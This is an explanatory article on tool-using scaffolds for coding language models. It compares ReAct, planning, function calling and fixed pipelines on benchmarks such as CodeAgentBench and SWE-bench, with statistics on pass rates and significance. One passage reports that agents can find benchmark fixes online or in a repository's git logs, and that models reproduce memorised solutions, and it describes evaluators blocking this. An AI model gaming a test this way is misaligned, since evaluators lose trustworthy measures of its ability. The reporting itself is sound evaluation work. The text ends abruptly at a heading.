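# Tool-using agent scaffolds for code-generating language models: ReAct, planning, function calling and fixed rules compared

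## What is an agent scaffold, and how is its effect measured?

An agent scaffold is the software around a language model that lets it work on a task in several steps, for example by searching files, editing code, running a program and reading the output. It consists of the prompts, the tools, the loop that connects them to the model, the handling of the history and the stopping rule. Many papers call it a harness. The model itself only takes in and produces text. Without a scaffold, it reads the request and writes the program in one reply, which is called direct generation and is the baseline for judging any scaffold.

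### One task, with and without tools

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) give an example in *CODEAGENT*. The task is to write a missing class, `RandomForest`, for a Python machine learning repository, based on the class's documentation. A random forest trains many decision trees, each on a random resample of the data, and combines their predictions. The repository already has a function `bootstrap_sample` in `rf.py` and a class `DecisionTree` in `dt.py`, and a correct `RandomForest` has to use both.

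Under direct generation, the model's input includes the documentation but neither file. The model may well guess that a tree class exists, but it also has to guess the class's name, its arguments and what its methods return, and one wrong guess is enough to fail the tests. Zhang and colleagues give a real example in which GPT-3.5, without tools, had to write a kernel class for a machine-learning library. It wrote a free-standing class because nothing in its input showed the library's base class, which had an abstract method for the new class to implement.

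Inside a scaffold, the model's first output on the `RandomForest` task might be a request to list everything that `dt.py` defines. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. The model then requests the source of `DecisionTree`, then that of `bootstrap_sample`. It writes the class, runs it on a toy dataset, gets an error about a misnamed argument, corrects the name and stops. A tool is an operation that the scaffold runs for the model. The agent loop is the repeated cycle of action, execution and result, and a step is one model call within it. The trajectory is the record of every output, tool call and result in the attempt.

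Whatever the model learns about the repository has to fit into its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Each step adds to the history, and one long error log can fill a good part of the window, so most scaffolds for long tasks need a way to shorten the history. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds and counted seven ways of doing this. The number of tools ranged from none in Aider, where the user directs the navigation, to 37 in Moatless Tools.

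Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent as a model plus a scaffold. They divide the scaffold into six parts: what the model observes, what enters its context, the control loop, the permitted actions, the stored state, and the checks on the result. In their view an agent must use feedback, so neither a single model call nor a script that carries out the same steps regardless of the results is an agent. Designers organise tool use in four main ways, which are ReAct, planning, function calling and the fixed pipeline. The fixed pipeline is a borderline case because the software sets the order of the steps.

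### Which tasks need tools

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, which was for years the standard test of code generation. It has 164 hand-written Python problems. Each prompt gives the function's name and arguments and a short description, often with worked examples, and an average of 7.7 tests per problem determine whether the answer is right. The prompt contains everything needed to solve the problem, so the model has nothing to look up. When Zhang and colleagues moved their scaffold to HumanEval, they dropped two of its five tools, the documentation reader and the symbol search, because neither applies to a standalone function. They kept web search, a format checker and a Python interpreter.

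Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, CodeAgentBench, has 101 functions and classes from real repositories, each depending on an average of 3.1 other pieces of code. This is closer to ordinary programming, since by an estimate they cite, more than 70% of functions in open-source projects are not standalone. HumanEval problems are standalone, so a gain there mostly reflects the benefit of running and correcting code. On a repository task, the scaffold can also help by finding the right files, so a result on one kind of task is weak evidence about the other.

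Three larger benchmarks carry most of the recent evidence.

**SWE-bench Verified** has 500 tasks from 12 Python repositories. Human developers checked that the tasks had clear descriptions and fair tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the model receives the codebase and the text of a real GitHub issue, and has to edit the files so that hidden tests pass, including both tests that failed before the fix and tests that already passed.

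**SWE-bench Pro** (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025) has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, 731 of them public. Its reference fixes average 107.4 lines over 4.1 files, while *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports an average of 13.3 lines over 1.2 files for SWE-bench Verified. *Bad Genius* (2026) describes a cleaned-up edition, SWE-Bench Pro V2, which keeps 642 tasks in Go, Python, JavaScript and TypeScript.

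**Terminal-Bench** gives the agent a command line and a job such as compiling a program, training a model or configuring a server. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with an instruction, a container to work in, tests and a reference solution. Version 2.1 includes repairs to 28 of them. As of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI led Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard with a score of 87.4%.

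SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both have serious flaws. OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that a strong model did not solve consistently and found material problems in 59.4% of them (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Every frontier model it tested could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 because it estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

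These flaws hurt a ranking of models more than a comparison of two scaffolds with the same model. The model will fail a task in both scaffolds if the tests reject every reasonable solution, and will probably pass in both if it has memorised the fix. Such tasks mainly reduce the number on which the scaffolds could differ, so the measured gap is likely to be smaller than on a clean set.

### The pass rate

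The pass rate is the share of tasks whose generated code passes all the tests on a single attempt. A fix that passes nineteen tests out of twenty counts as a failure. Differences between pass rates are in percentage points, or points for short.

Another name for the pass rate is pass@1, the simplest case of a family of measures called pass@k. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task is correct. The obvious way to estimate it is to make $k$ attempts and look, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number $n$ of programs per task, count the $c$ that pass, and calculate

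$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs drawn at random from the $n$ all come from the $n-c$ wrong ones. One minus that is the chance of drawing at least one correct program, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks. If a model writes five programs for a task and two pass, pass@1 is 2/5, or 0.40, and pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.70. The textbook formula $1-(1-p)^k$ with the observed $p = 0.40$ would give only 0.64 for pass@2, and Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

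The score depends heavily on $k$. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem, and 70.2% with a hundred. But achieving the second figure in practice would require running the hidden tests on all hundred programs and keeping one that passes. An agent loop also makes repeated attempts, but without access to the hidden tests. It relies on checks that the model writes or finds in the repository, and it submits one answer. Its score is therefore still a pass@1 and is directly comparable with the pass@1 of direct generation, even though the agent may have used many more model calls.

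### What a fair comparison holds fixed

On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original SWE-bench, GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold that retrieved relevant text and put it in the prompt to 28.3% with a scaffold named CodeR. OpenAI took both figures from the public leaderboard. The gap suggests that scaffolds matter, but it is a poor measure of a scaffold's effect because leaderboard entries come from different teams with their own settings.

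Rombaut argues that a benchmark score combines the effects of the scaffold, the model, the prompts, the iteration limit and the cost cap. One earlier analysis of trajectories compared a scaffold running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with another running DeepSeek-V3, so nobody can tell whether the scaffold or the model caused the difference. For a related reason, the maintainers of SWE-bench keep two leaderboards for SWE-bench Verified, a full one that is open to any system and a bash-only one for comparing models. Deng and colleagues likewise gave every model the same scaffold and prompt and at most 50 turns. A study of scaffolds has to vary the scaffold instead, while keeping the same tasks and the same model, including its version and reasoning setting.

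Limits on steps and time are easier to overlook. *SWE-Touch* allowed 100 steps on ordinary tasks and 500 on longer ones. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) set no step limit for one of its scaffolds, mini-swe-agent, but the evaluation stopped the agent after 2,940 seconds and graded whatever patch was there. A step limit favours scaffolds that get more done per model call, while a time limit favours those whose calls are quick, so results obtained under different limits are not strictly comparable.

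Network access matters because the benchmarks draw on public repositories, so an agent with access can often find the correct fix online. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the agent could reach only the model's own server while it worked. The network was open before and after, partly because 32 tasks download packages during testing. Blocking the network may not be enough. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports a change to the official SWE-bench Pro image to stop agents from finding the answer in the repository's git logs. Unequal access can bias a comparison in either direction. In *Raven* (2026), some runs of the paper's own scaffold blocked 35 code-hosting and search domains, while its runs of other systems did not, which if anything put its own scaffold at a disadvantage.

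The same scaffold and model can also score differently when the test environment changes. The Terminal-Bench (2026) notes for version 2.1 list nine tasks where outside software had changed since the benchmark's release, and eight where a valid approach could not reliably finish within the computing resources allowed. After the repairs, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 12.1% higher. Someone comparing scores across the two versions could therefore credit a scaffold with a gain that came from the repairs.

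### Counting disagreements

Suppose scaffolds A and B run the same model on the same tasks, and B solves a few more. The natural test is the exact McNemar test, which ignores tasks that both solve or both fail, because those tasks don't show which scaffold is better. It compares the number of tasks that only A solves with the number that only B solves.

If there were no real difference between them, each disagreement would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. Let $b$ be the number of tasks only A solved, $c$ the number only B solved, and $m = b + c$. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this lopsided from $m$ fair coins:

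$$p = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{m}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m\right)$$

The factor of two is needed because either scaffold could have outperformed the other. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when $p$ is below 0.05, the 5% level.

The split is most lopsided when all disagreements go the same way. The sum then has a single term, and $p = 2 \times (1/2)^m$. Five disagreements, all in favour of B, give 2/32, or 0.0625. Six give 2/64, or 0.031. For the same gap, disagreements in the other direction raise the p-value. A gap of five from a 6–1 split, for example, has a p-value of 0.125. A gap of fewer than six tasks can therefore never reach the 5% level, however large the benchmark. The size of a six-task gap in percentage points depends on the number of tasks in the benchmark.

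| Benchmark | Tasks | Six tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 6.7 |
| CodeAgentBench | 101 | 5.9 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 642 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 731 | 0.8 |

A gap of six tasks is the minimum for statistical significance, and it is usually not enough. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, with the model GLM-5.3, mini-swe-agent solved 15 tasks that a scaffold named Pi did not, and Pi solved 21 that mini-swe-agent did not. The gap is exactly six, and $p$ is 0.41. The two scaffolds may still differ, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 points in Pi's favour to 0.9 points in favour of mini-swe-agent. With another model, Kimi K3, Pi solved 6 tasks that a third scaffold, OpenCode, did not, and OpenCode solved 17 that Pi did not. Here the difference is 1.7 points and $p$ is 0.03. Such a small difference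 is detectable because both scaffolds ran on the same tasks. With two separate samples of 642 tasks and pass rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.8 points, too large to detect a difference of 1.7 points.

A rerun repeats the same model in the same scaffold on the same tasks. Two reruns will also disagree on some tasks, because models normally pick their words partly at random and one different choice early on can change the rest of the trajectory. The exact test allows for these chance disagreements, since they fall evenly on both sides, but they add to both $b$ and $c$ and make a real difference harder to detect. Running each task several times reduces the problem. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard's standard command runs every task five times, and its scores come with a margin, such as 83.8% ± 1.2. *Bad Genius* also uses five runs, averaging over the runs of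 each task and then over tasks. Each task's result is then a fraction instead of a pass or a fail, so the exact McNemar test no longer applies directly, and a comparison has to use the per-task averages.

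## How do ReAct, planning, function calling and fixed rules work?

ReAct, planning and the fixed pipeline differ in who decides the next step, and when. Function calling is a format for the model's requests, and a scaffold can use it with any of the other three. Zhang and colleagues treated all four as strategies and ran them in CodeAgent with the same five tools, so those tools and the `RandomForest` task make a convenient common example.

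### CodeAgent's five tools

| Tool | Call | What the scaffold returns |
|---|---|---|
| Website search | `WebSearch(input_query)` | A summary of the most relevant web pages |
| Documentation reading | `DocSearch(input_name)` | Passages of the repository's documentation about a class or function |
| Code symbol navigation | `SymbolSearch(module_path or input_name)` | For a file, the names it defines; for a name, its source code |
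| Format checker | `FormatCheck()` | The latest code, reformatted |
| Code interpreter | `PythonREPL(input_code)` | The output or error from running a program in the repository |

Most of these tools are thin wrappers around existing software. The web search uses DuckDuckGo, and the model summarises the pages. Zhang and colleagues blocked sites that might contain the answers. `DocSearch` ranks passages with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives rare words more weight. `SymbolSearch` uses tree-sitter, a parser that works out the structure of a source file without running it, and `FormatCheck` is the Python formatter Black. The model has to write its own test cases for the interpreter.

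For `RandomForest`, a careful run needs `SymbolSearch` at least twice, to read `DecisionTree` and `bootstrap_sample`, and `PythonREPL` at least once, to catch mistakes. Searching the web is hardly necessary, since any recent model can already describe a random forest.

### ReAct

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, proposed that a model should write down its reasoning between its actions. The name is short for reasoning and acting. The algorithm is:

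1. The scaffold gives the model the task, the available tools and the full history so far.
2. The model writes a thought in ordinary language, then an action.
3. The scaffold runs the action and adds the result, known as an observation, to the history.
4. The loop returns to the first step, unless the model has given a final answer or reached the step limit.

In Yao and colleagues' notation, the agent at step $t$ has the context

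$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ an action. It draws its next action from a probability distribution $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. Without thoughts, the agent can choose only from the set $\mathcal{A}$ of actions that the environment understands. ReAct enlarges this set to $\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. A thought is an element of $\mathcal{L}$. It changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation, but it joins the context, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, and can influence every later choice.

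Yao and colleagues first tested ReAct on tasks that did not involve code. For question answering, they gave the model, Google's PaLM-540B, three actions: search Wikipedia for a page, find a string on the page, and finish with an answer. The model learned the format only from a few human-written worked examples in its prompt. They limited it to seven steps per question because more did not help. Coding scaffolds often allow many more steps.

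To test whether the thoughts mattered, Yao and colleagues removed them from the examples and left the actions. On HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, accuracy fell only from 27.4% to 25.7%. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the success rate fell much more, from 71% to 45%, using the best of six prompts for each version. Without thoughts, the model lost track of where it was in the task or failed to split the goal into smaller ones.

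*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this explanation. It finds that success in ALFWorld depends on how closely the examples in the prompt resemble the task, not on interleaving thoughts with actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms affected the results. The criticism concerns ReAct as a way of prompting with examples, so it applies less to a model that learned to use tools in training and gets no examples. But it does weaken the original paper as evidence that written thoughts help.

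The `RandomForest` run sketched earlier is a ReAct run. ReAct's weakness is that every good decision is optional. After seeing the name `DecisionTree` in the listing of `dt.py`, the model might write its class without reading which arguments the constructor takes, or submit the class without running it. In CodeAgent, GPT-3.5 under ReAct called the interpreter only 0.22 times per task. Zhang and colleagues also describe a run in which the model executed code that seemed to serve no purpose, and they saw this in other cases too.

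An agent can also get stuck repeating itself. Yao and colleagues examined 50 failed HotpotQA trajectories and attributed 47% to faulty reasoning. In this group, the model often repeated the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% failed because a search returned nothing useful and the model did not recover. A coding agent that searches for `bootstrap` and gets no match could easily fail in the same way.

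Later scaffolds add safeguards to the ReAct loop. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes plain ReAct as simple but prone to acting too early. The paper's scaffold can first send the conversation to a separate thinking model, which cannot act because it has no tools. It also pauses for approval when it detects repeated tool calls.

### Planning

In planning, the model lists its subtasks before it does anything else. CodeAgent draws on the version in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which aimed to stop models from skipping necessary steps. When told to think step by step, GPT-3 had left out a necessary step in 12 of 100 sampled grade-school mathematics problems. *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* instead asks the model to understand the problem, devise a plan and then carry it out. This raised average accuracy on six arithmetic datasets from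 70.4% to 72.9%, and to 76.7% with further instructions to extract the relevant numbers and calculate intermediate results carefully.

There are no tools in Plan-and-Solve and no loop. The model writes the plan and the solution in one reply, and a second prompt only extracts the final number. For arithmetic this is enough, because the problem statement contains all the facts. A repository task is different, and Zhang and colleagues had to add tools, which gives the following algorithm:

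1. The model reads the task and writes a list of subtasks.
2. The model takes the next subtask and, if it is complex, chooses a tool to help with it.
3. The scaffold runs the tool and returns the result.
4. The run ends when the model has worked through the list and written the program.

In the notation above, the model first writes a plan $p$ from the task alone and then draws each action from $\pi(a_t \mid c_t, p)$. The model still chooses its actions, but it largely decides their order at the start, when it knows least about the repository.

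For `RandomForest`, someone who has not seen the code might sensibly plan to write a function that draws random samples, write a decision tree, train many trees and combine their votes. The repository already has the sampler in `rf.py` and the tree in `dt.py`, but a model that follows the plan will write both again. Its tree may have different defaults from the repository's, and its sampler may draw different rows from the same random seed, so a correct random forest could still fail the tests. A better plan would start by searching the repository, but its later steps would still be guesses about what the search will find.

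One remedy is to let the model revise its plan after each result, though Zhang and colleagues describe no such step. Revision makes planning more like ReAct, since Yao and colleagues list making and adjusting plans among the uses of a thought. The remaining difference is that the plan is a separate document, which the scaffold can keep in the model's input, show to a user or pass to another model.

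### Function calling

OpenAI introduced function calling on 13 June 2023 for `gpt-4-0613` and `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613`. *Function calling and other API updates* (OpenAI, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained both models to detect when a request needs a function and to reply with JSON arguments that fit the function's signature.

The scaffold first declares each tool. In the format of OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's current guide for developers, a declaration of CodeAgent's symbol search could look like this:

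```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "symbol_search",
  "description": "List the names a file defines, or return the source of one class or function.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "target": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "A file such as dt.py, or a name such as DecisionTree"
      }
    },
    "required": ["target"],
    "additionalProperties": false
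  },
  "strict": true
}
```

The scaffold sends this with the task. If the model needs the tool, its response contains a structured call:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_17",
  "name": "symbol_search",
  "arguments": "{\"target\": \"DecisionTree\"}"
}
```

The model has not run anything at this point. The scaffold reads the call, performs the search and sends back the result under the same identifier:

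```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
  "call_id": "call_17",
  "output": "class DecisionTree:\n    def __init__(self, ...): ..."
}
```

The model then either makes another call or gives its final response.

In early ReAct scaffolds, the model wrote an action such as `Action: SymbolSearch(DecisionTree)` in the middle of its text, and the scaffold found it with a pattern match. This failed if the model wrote "I will now look up DecisionTree" instead or misspelled the tool's name. `PythonREPL` calls were especially hard to parse because the argument was a whole program with its own brackets and quotation marks, and the scaffold had to work out where the program ended. The scaffold also had to stop the model after each action, or the model might carry on and invent the observation.

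Rombaut found several ways of handling this among the 13 scaffolds he studied. SWE-agent has ten output parsers so it can work with models that follow different conventions. AutoCodeRover lets the model describe in ordinary language which searches to run, then uses a second model call to convert the description into JSON, with up to five retries. A task can take 15 rounds of searching, so this can add 15 or more model calls.

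Function calling moves most of this work to the model's provider, though the model still reads and writes text. OpenAI inserts the function declarations into the system message in a syntax the model was trained on, so each tool takes up part of the context window and costs money as input. OpenAI's guide suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn. Calls reliably match the declared structure only when the `strict` setting is on.

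A call can match the declared structure and still be wrong. On the `RandomForest` task, the model could ask for `Decision_Tree`, a valid string that names nothing in the repository. It could also respond without calling a tool. In many current scaffolds, a response with no tool call ends the task, as *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) explains for its own loop and for coding agents. A model that writes that it will check `dt.py` next but omits the call would therefore end its own run. *ToolSelf* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by requiring the model to call an explicit `terminate` tool with a summary and a completion status.

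Function calling does not determine the order of the actions. Under the default setting in OpenAI's guide, the model decides whether to call a tool and which one, so the loop is essentially ReAct. In *OpenAI*, a blog post from the day function calling was announced, Willison described it as "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". But the scaffold can require the model to call some tool, or force it to call a particular function. A developer can build a fixed pipeline that uses function calling throughout by forcing a different function at each stage. The model can also write a plan first and carry it out through structured calls.

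*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) explicitly combines ReAct with structured calls. Its agents, which run on four models including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, produce visible planning text, where available, followed by a structured call. The text serves as the ReAct thought and the call as the action. Many newer models reason before they answer without being asked to. For these models, OpenAI tells developers to send the reasoning items back with the tool results, which keeps the thought in the history even if the prompt doesn't mention ReAct.

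Unlike in the original loop, the model can request several tools in one response. For `RandomForest`, it could ask for the source of `DecisionTree` and `bootstrap_sample` together and save a step. It has to choose both searches before seeing either result. That works here, but it wouldn't if the second search depended on the first. In *MCP-AgentBench* (2025), o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still tended to make one call per step, while GPT-4o could make several.

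In CodeAgent, Zhang and colleagues say that their function-calling strategy interacts with the tools much as ReAct does, but differs in what the model writes and how it formats its calls. A difference in results between the two strategies therefore mostly reflects the formats and the models' training in them. The two can be compared only on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models tested with function calling.

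### Fixed rules

CodeAgent's rule-based strategy copies the routine of a methodical programmer, who reads first, then writes, then checks. The scaffold leads the model through these stages:

1. **Web search.** The model looks for useful information online.
2. **Documentation reading.** It searches the repository's documentation for relevant classes and functions.
3. **Code symbol navigation.** It selects related classes and functions and reads their source code.
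4. **Generation.** It writes the program from what it has gathered.
5. **Format check.** The formatter checks and tidies the program.
6. **Interpreter.** The model runs the program on test cases and corrects the errors.

At each stage that uses a tool, the model can call the tool repeatedly until it chooses to move on or reaches a limit. Zhang and colleagues give a limit of three as an example, which allows at most 15 tool calls per run. The run ends after the last stage.

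The model still has a good deal of freedom. It writes the search queries, picks the classes to read, decides whether to look again and makes the corrections, but it cannot skip ahead to a later stage or return to an earlier one. This pipeline is also less rigid than some, because the results of each stage feed into the next and error messages go back to the model. Agentless, for example, passes no feedback between its stages.

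On the `RandomForest` task, the rules guard against the most likely errors of the other strategies. The model has to look at the repository's code before writing its own, so it has a good chance of finding `DecisionTree`, and it cannot submit the class without reaching the interpreter. The first stage is probably unhelpful, and could even mislead the model if it finds a tutorial for a popular library and copies argument names that this repository does not use.

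A more serious problem can arise if the model read `DecisionTree` in the third stage but never looked at `bootstrap_sample` because it assumed it knew what the function returns. If the program crashes in the sixth stage on the line that calls `bootstrap_sample`, a ReAct model would look up the function, but here the navigation stage is over. The model has to repair the line from the error message and whatever source code is already in its history. Printing the function's output in the interpreter might be enough, but this uses one of its three attempts. Fixed rules work best when the designer can predict what information the task will need.

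CodeAgent's results are partly consistent with this, since the rule-based strategy scored highest with nearly every model on a benchmark whose tasks all need similar kinds of information.

### How current coding agents combine them

Few coding agents use just one of these strategies. Rombaut identifies five building blocks in the source code of the 13 scaffolds he studied: the ReAct loop; a cycle of generating, testing and repairing; planning followed by execution; repeated attempts at the whole task; and tree search, which explores several alternative next actions instead of one. Eleven of the 13 combine at least two. Agentless and mini-swe-agent come closest to using a single strategy. Agentless is only a pipeline, and mini-swe-agent is only a ReAct loop with the command shell as its single tool.

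ReAct is the most common foundation and the main control structure in seven of the scaffolds: SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cline, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. Rombaut considers who drives the loop perhaps the most fundamental distinction between scaffolds, which divide as follows.

| Who chooses the next step | Scaffolds |
|---|---|
| The user | Aider |
| The scaffold, with model decisions inside each stage | Agentless, AutoCodeRover |
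| The scaffold between stages, the model within them | Prometheus |
| The model | SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cline, OpenCode, mini-swe-agent, Moatless Tools, DARS-Agent |

The middle rows show how fixed rules and ReAct can work together. AutoCodeRover runs its stages in a fixed order, but in the search stage the model can use eight read-only tools over many rounds. The patch stage has no tools, and the model writes the fix from what it has found. Prometheus runs a ReAct loop inside each stage and uses fixed conditions to choose the next stage, such as whether it has reproduced the bug. It also limits which tools each stage can use. The stage that verifies a fix has only a tool for running commands and none for editing files, although a shell command can still change a file.

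Aider is a special case because the user picks the files and the model has no tools to call. After the model writes its edits, the scaffold automatically runs a code checker and the tests, then sends any errors back for another try, up to a set number of rounds. This loop closely resembles the last stage of CodeAgent's rules.

Planning is usually a mode that the agent can enter and leave. Cline has a plan mode and an act mode, which can use different models, and the agent switches modes by calling a tool. OpenCode has a separate planning agent that cannot use the editing tools on most files but can still use the command shell. Both let the model inspect the repository before it commits to a plan, which removes the main weakness of the `RandomForest` plan above.

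When Agentless runs on Anthropic's models, it uses function calling only as a reliable way to get edits in a structured form. The model calls an editing tool, and the scaffold answers every call with the same message that the edit succeeded. The scaffold applies the edits only afterwards, and the model never sees the edited file.

The choice of loop can be a setting. Moatless Tools has a component that makes a single model call and executes the resulting actions. Running it repeatedly gives an ordinary ReAct agent. The same component also works without changes in a Monte Carlo tree search, which scores different branches and explores the promising ones further.

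Rombaut's survey describes designs and did not measure how well they work. He examined one fixed version of each scaffold, as of early 2026, when several were changing quickly. He could not include Claude Code and other products whose source code is not public. He classified the scaffolds alone, with AI assistance, then checked 296 of his claims against the code again: 267 held up, 19 needed correction, mostly of line numbers, and he accepted 10 as minor simplifications. His broad picture is therefore probably sound for open-source agents. For future experiments, Rombaut recommends changing one element, such as the loop, while keeping the model and the tools the same. Such experiments seem more useful than comparing a "ReAct agent" with a "pipeline agent", because those usually also differ in their tools and in how they handle the history.

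## What did the first side-by-side comparison of the four strategies find?

In CodeAgent, the rule-based strategy did best, ReAct and function calling were close behind, and planning helped much less. Zhang and colleagues presented the comparison at the ACL conference in August 2024. All nine models date from 2023 or earlier, so the pass rates are out of date. The design is still useful because all four strategies used the same tools and tasks.

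### Results on CodeAgentBench

The 101 tasks come from five Python repositories: 57 from the machine-learning library numpy-ml, 21 from the database tinydb, 12 from the networking library websockets, and 11 from two smaller projects. Zhang and colleagues divide the numpy-ml tasks into 22 easy ones, which average 10.9 lines and 0.3 dependencies on other repository code, and 35 hard ones, which average 85.4 lines and 2.6 dependencies.

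The paper reports pass rates on 101 tasks as percentages, each of which converts to a whole number of tasks solved. The table gives that number, with the published pass rate in brackets.

| Model | Direct | Rule-based | ReAct | Planning | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 22 (21.8) | 38 (37.6) | 35 (34.7) | 26 (25.7) | 35 (34.7) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 20 (19.8) | 32 (31.7) | 31 (30.7) | 22 (21.8) | 29 (28.7) |
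| GPT-3-davinci | 17 (16.8) | 25 (24.8) | 23 (22.8) | 19 (18.8) | – |
| DeepSeek-33B | 14 (13.9) | 25 (24.8) | 21 (20.8) | 16 (15.8) | – |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 11 (10.9) | 13 (12.9) | 12 (11.9) | 12 (11.9) | – |
| Claude-2 | 9 (8.9) | 11 (10.9) | 10 (9.9) | 10 (9.9) | – |
| WizardCoder-34B | 2 (2.0) | 7 (6.9) | 5 (5.0) | 4 (4.0) | – |
| CodeLLaMA-34B | 2 (2.0) | 5 (5.0) | 4 (4.0) | 4 (4.0) | – |
| Vicuna-13B | 1 (1.0) | 1 (1.0) | 0 (0.0) | 0 (0.0) | – |

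The abstract reports improvements of 2.0 to 15.8 points. This range leaves out Vicuna-13B, which gained nothing from the rules and lost its only solved task under ReAct and planning. The paper also reports relative improvements of up to 250%, but that figure comes from WizardCoder solving seven tasks instead of two.

CodeAgent tested function calling with only two models. Function calling solved two fewer tasks than ReAct with GPT-3.5 and the same number with GPT-4-turbo, so these results give no reason to prefer either format.

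### Which differences are larger than chance?

The exact McNemar test requires the number of tasks on which two strategies disagreed. The table gives only totals, but these still limit the range of possible p-values.

With GPT-4-turbo, the rules solved 38 tasks and direct generation solved 22. The $p$-value for this difference depends on how many tasks both solved. If the rules solved all 22 of direct generation's tasks plus 16 more, $p$ is about 0.00003. If they solved none of the 22, which is hardly believable, $p$ is 0.052, and even one shared task lowers it to 0.048. A more plausible split, with 20 tasks gained and 4 lost, gives 0.0015. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain the gain.

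The gains of 12 tasks for GPT-3.5 and 11 for DeepSeek-33B are probably real too. GPT-3's gain of eight is significant only if the rules failed on no more than two of the tasks that direct generation had solved. The other five models each gained five tasks or fewer, below the minimum of six needed for significance.

By the same criterion, the fixed rules' lead over ReAct cannot be significant on any single model. The lead is four tasks with DeepSeek-33B, three with GPT-4-turbo, two each with GPT-3 and WizardCoder, and one with each of the other five models. Planning never beats direct generation by more than four tasks, so its gains cannot be significant on any single model either. Its deficit against the fixed rules is larger, at 12 tasks with GPT-4-turbo, 10 with GPT-3.5 and 9 with DeepSeek-33B.

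### Why nine models are not nine independent tests

The rules beat ReAct with all nine models, though by small margins. All nine models worked on the same 101 tasks with the same prompts, so their results are not independent. If they were, nine results in the same direction would have a p-value of 2/512, or 0.004, and the small margins would hardly matter.

Suppose the documentation for two tinydb tasks happens to contain most of the answer. The rules send every model to the documentation, while a ReAct model may never read it. Several models could then gain the same two tasks under the rules, and one accident of the benchmark would look like several confirmations that the rules work better. A badly worded ReAct prompt could have a similar effect by holding back every model. Zhang and colleagues warn that models are very sensitive to prompts.

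Outcomes depend heavily on the task. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the identity of the task accounts for 31.7% of the variation in results, the model for 2.65% and the scaffold for 0.29%, and most of the rest is variation from run to run. In *Continue or Restart?* (2026), the scaffolds SWE-agent and OpenHands ran on 7,102 shared tasks, and their solve rates per task had a rank correlation of 0.67. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or have characteristics in common. Four of CodeAgent's nine models are Meta's Llama models or descendants of them, and three more are from OpenAI.

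A standard formula shows how quickly this reduces the evidence. If $k$ results have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same items and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth only 2.18 independent judges. A unanimous result needs at least six independent votes to reach the 5% level. By the formula, nine models fall below six once the average correlation exceeds 0.0625.

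The relevant correlation for CodeAgent is probably lower than 0.391, because a task that is hard for every model is hard under both strategies and so doesn't affect the comparison. The relevant correlation depends on whether the rules' advantage falls on the same tasks with different models, which only task-by-task results could show. The consistent direction is therefore some evidence for the rules, but much less than one would infer from 0.004.

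CodeAgentBench's small number of repositories is also a problem. Tasks from one repository can share structure, so *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) adds a check that averages the differences within each repository, then tests how many repositories favour each side. CodeAgentBench could not pass this check with only five repositories, because $p$ would be 0.0625 even if all five favoured the rules.

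### The same order on HumanEval

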